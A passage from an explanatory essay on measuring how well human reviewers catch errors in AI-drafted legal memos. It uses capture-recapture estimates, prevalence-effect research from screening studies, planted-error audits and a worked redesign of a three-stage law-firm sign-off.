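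A law firm has no such register, and complaints are a poor substitute because a client who leaves a contract on bad advice may never find out it was bad, or may settle quietly and hire another firm. The firm could choose 100 memos at random a year after approval, ask each client what happened, and check whether later events contradicted the advice. It should fix the length of follow-up in advance, since a longer one makes the same reviewers look worse. It should also keep each reviewer's original verdict so that it can identify who approved a memo that proved wrong.

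Follow-up is slow. After a year, the firm may be using a different AI system, and the junior lawyer may have become a good reviewer or left. Follow-up also counts some problems as missed errors when reviewers could not have known about them. A new judgment can make a memo wrong after the partner has signed it, just as some interval cancers grow after the screen. However, follow-up is the only one of these methods that shows which errors hurt clients.

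### Estimating the misses from the overlap

If two reviewers check the same outputs without seeing each other's findings, their overlap contains information about the errors that neither found. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, sets out an argument by the mathematician George Pólya about two proofreaders. Suppose a text contains N errors, of which the first proofreader finds a share p and the second a share q. They find about n₁ = pN and n₂ = qN errors. If they work independently, about m = pqN errors are on both lists. Then

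n₁ · n₂ / m ≈ (pN · qN) / pqN = N

The method is called capture-recapture because ecologists use it to estimate animal populations by marking the animals they catch and counting how many turn up in a second catch.

Suppose one lawyer finds 30 errors in a batch of memos and another finds 24, with 18 on both lists. The estimated total is 30 × 24 / 18 = 40. Together the lawyers found 36 different errors, so they both missed about four. The first lawyer's estimated catch rate is 75% (18 of the 24 errors the second found), and the second's is 60% (18 of the 30 the first found).

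*Hepatitis A surveillance* uses a version of the formula for small samples to count unreported infections. Here, that version gives almost the same total, with a 95% confidence interval from about 34 to 45. The lawyers have already found 36, so they may have missed none or as many as nine.

That interval assumes that reviewers miss errors independently, but their misses usually correlate. In the earlier example of 20 easy and 20 hard errors, each reviewer finds 28 on average. They share about 23 of these, because both find nearly all the easy ones. The capture-recapture formula then gives 28 × 28 / 23, or about 34 errors in total. Together the reviewers found about 33, so the estimate implies that they both missed only one error, when they actually missed seven. Finding the same easy errors increases the overlap and lowers the estimate, so capture-recapture underestimates the remaining errors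 when reviewers tend to miss the same ones.

Software engineers have used capture-recapture since 1992 to decide whether to inspect a document again. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the estimates were much too low. With at least three reviewers, a firm can start to estimate how much their findings depend on each other.

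Other mistakes push the estimate up. If the first lawyer's list also included ten false complaints that the second lawyer didn't make, the estimate would rise from 40 to 53. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, measured this effect in a computer-checked proof, where they knew the right count. A text search whose matches were correct 82% of the time led to an estimate 1.22 times the right count. So someone has to confirm each finding before the firm counts it. The reviewers must also look for the same kinds of error. If one checks citations and the other checks arguments, they will have almost no findings in common, and the formula will give a total that is far too large.

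People often disagree about what counts as an error in AI-written text. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people marked 176 and 154 errors in the same summaries, but their marks overlapped little. Capture-recapture would therefore work better for invented citations, which a lawyer can check in a database, than for weak arguments.

A firm can also test whether misses are random lapses or errors that a reviewer would never find, by having the reviewer check the same items twice. Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024) did this in *Errors in visual search*, where people looked for a letter T among Ls in the same pictures twice. If people miss 30% of the targets each time and their misses are random, they should miss only 9% both times, as two independent reviewers would. When the letters were clearly visible, nearly all the misses were random.

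A firm could give a reviewer the same planted errors several months apart, though the reviewer may remember them, since people remember memos better than pictures of letters. Missing different errors each time would be a reason to add a second reading, while missing the same ones would be a reason to find a different kind of reviewer.

### People miss more when errors are rare

All these measurements depend on how often errors occur, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the prevalence effect). In one laboratory version of baggage screening, the share of threats people missed was four times as high when 1% of bags contained a threat as when half did.

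*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one (g = −1.80, a very large effect), but they could tell targets from everything else about as well as when targets were more common. So they missed more targets and typically raised fewer false alarms. Small studies tended to show larger effects, which suggests that the average is somewhat inflated. Professionals were about as susceptible as novices.

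The Stockholm study used 758 mammograms from routine screening, half of them from women who had cancer or developed it within two years. At least one of the two readers had flagged 34% of these mammograms in the original screening, where cancer was rare. When other radiologists later read the 758 as one set, they flagged 59%.

| After consensus | Original screening | Set rich in cancers |
|---|---|---|
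| Women with cancer recalled (of 379) | 232 (61%) | 307 (81%) |
| Healthy women recalled (of 379) | 6 (2%) | 124 (33%) |

Nobody told the radiologists how many of the women had cancer, but they presumably noticed that it was common. Besides the difference in how common cancer was, the later radiologists had no earlier images to help them dismiss harmless spots, and they knew a false alarm would not send a real woman to hospital.

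Evans and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect. Months after planting their cases in routine work, they asked six of the same radiologists to read all 100 in one sitting. The miss rate fell from 30% to 12%. Of the 15 cancers missed in routine work, all six readers now found the same seven, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The radiologists still knew they were in a study, but if anything that should have made them less motivated than they were at work.

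A test full of errors overstates how well reviewers do in ordinary work. An organisation should instead spread planted errors thinly through routine drafts. Evans and colleagues did the equivalent with mammograms, adding 50 that showed cancer to routine screening. This raised the share with cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%.

Planting many errors can lead reviewers to catch more real ones, but it can also lead them to raise more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) tested students who looked for simulated tumours. In one arrangement, two students read each image. In the other, one student read each image and used the time saved to read extra images with planted tumours, which raised the share of images with a tumour from 4% to 44%. The students in the second arrangement found more of the tumours that weren't planted. But their false alarms nearly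 tripled, to about 20%, and they were no better at telling tumours from the background. That is too many false alarms for a screening service, but a firm might accept them if a lawyer can dismiss each one in two minutes.

The mix of planted errors also matters, because people tend to miss kinds they rarely see. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If a firm plants mostly false citations, its reviewers may become good at finding those and still miss other kinds of error.

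For AI outputs that are usually right, the prevalence effect removes some of the benefit of a better system. Suppose an improved AI system makes errors in 1% of memos instead of 4%. If reviewers kept missing 30% of errors, the number that escape would fall from 12 to 3 per 1,000 memos. If the miss rate rose to 50%, 5 would escape. Clients would still be better off, but a firm that relied on its old catch rate would underestimate the remaining errors. A second reviewer, who faces even rarer errors, may miss a larger share still. (The laboratory studies used pictures, so all this is an analogy when applied to reading memos.)

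Feedback can make the problem worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger effect when people learned after every case whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that nothing was there. Individual feedback reduced loafing in the Berlin experiments, but reviewers should therefore probably get it as a regular summary that includes their misses. Only one publication in the meta-analysis tested summaries.

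### Redesigning a three-stage sign-off

In this invented example, a firm produces 5,000 AI-drafted memos a year, about 200 of which contain a serious error. A junior lawyer, a senior lawyer and a partner approve each memo in turn, and each sees the earlier corrections. For a year, the firm plants 100 errors in the drafts and records who catches them. It also counts the real errors each person finds.

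| Stage | Hours | Planted errors caught | Real errors found | Hours per real error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 1,250 | 60 of 100 | 120 | 10 |
| Senior | 1,000 | 2 of 40 | 4 | 250 |
| Partner | 500 | 10 of 38 | 20 | 25 |

The firm plants every error before the junior's review. If it planted new ones afterwards, the senior would get easy errors that the junior normally removes, and the senior's catch rate would look too high.

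The senior catches almost none of the errors that the junior misses. Chance could explain some of this, but the true catch rate is unlikely to be above about 17%. At least some of the remaining errors can be found, because the partner catches 10 of the 38 that the senior passes, in half the time. The junior's review may be anchoring the senior, or the senior may be relying on the partner to catch errors.

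The next year, the senior reads only a random fifth of the memos, but starts from the original drafts and cannot see the junior's verdict. This takes 30 minutes per memo instead of 12, and settling disagreements takes another 50 hours, for a total of 550 hours. The 1,000 sampled drafts contain about 40 real errors. The junior finds 24 and the senior finds 22, with 16 in common, so the senior adds six. That is about 92 hours per extra error instead of 250. If the partner still catches about a quarter of what is left, about 55 real errors go undetected over the year, compared with 56 before, and the firm saves 450 hours.

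The firm can also use the blinded sample to check the junior's catch rate. Capture-recapture estimates 24 × 22 / 16 = 33 errors in total, which would mean that the junior catches 73%, compared with 60% of the planted errors. When capture-recapture gives the higher rate, the firm should suspect that its lawyers miss the same errors.

The firm could spend the saved hours on about 800 more blinded readings, this time of the riskiest memos. If its risk ranking worked as well as the one for the Pali translations, those memos would contain errors about twice as often as average, and the senior would find about ten more errors. About 47 errors would then go undetected, and the total reviewing time would be 2,750 hours, the same as at the start.

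If the senior had found nothing new even when blinded, more reading would be pointless, and a separate task would be a better use of the time. For example, before anyone opens the draft, the senior could work from the client's question to list the points and judgments that a good memo must cover. The junior could then compare the memo with the list, which might reveal a missing judgment that rereading would not.

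Whichever change it makes, the firm should plant new errors and measure the whole chain again, because the junior and the partner may work differently once they know that the senior no longer reads every memo. It should also count the time spent writing, tracking and removing the errors, perhaps an hour each. A hundred planted errors are enough to show that a stage is useless but not to confirm a small improvement. If 28 escaped in the first year and 24 in the second, the difference could easily be chance, and the firm would need nearly 1,900 planted errors a year to reliably detect an improvement of that size.
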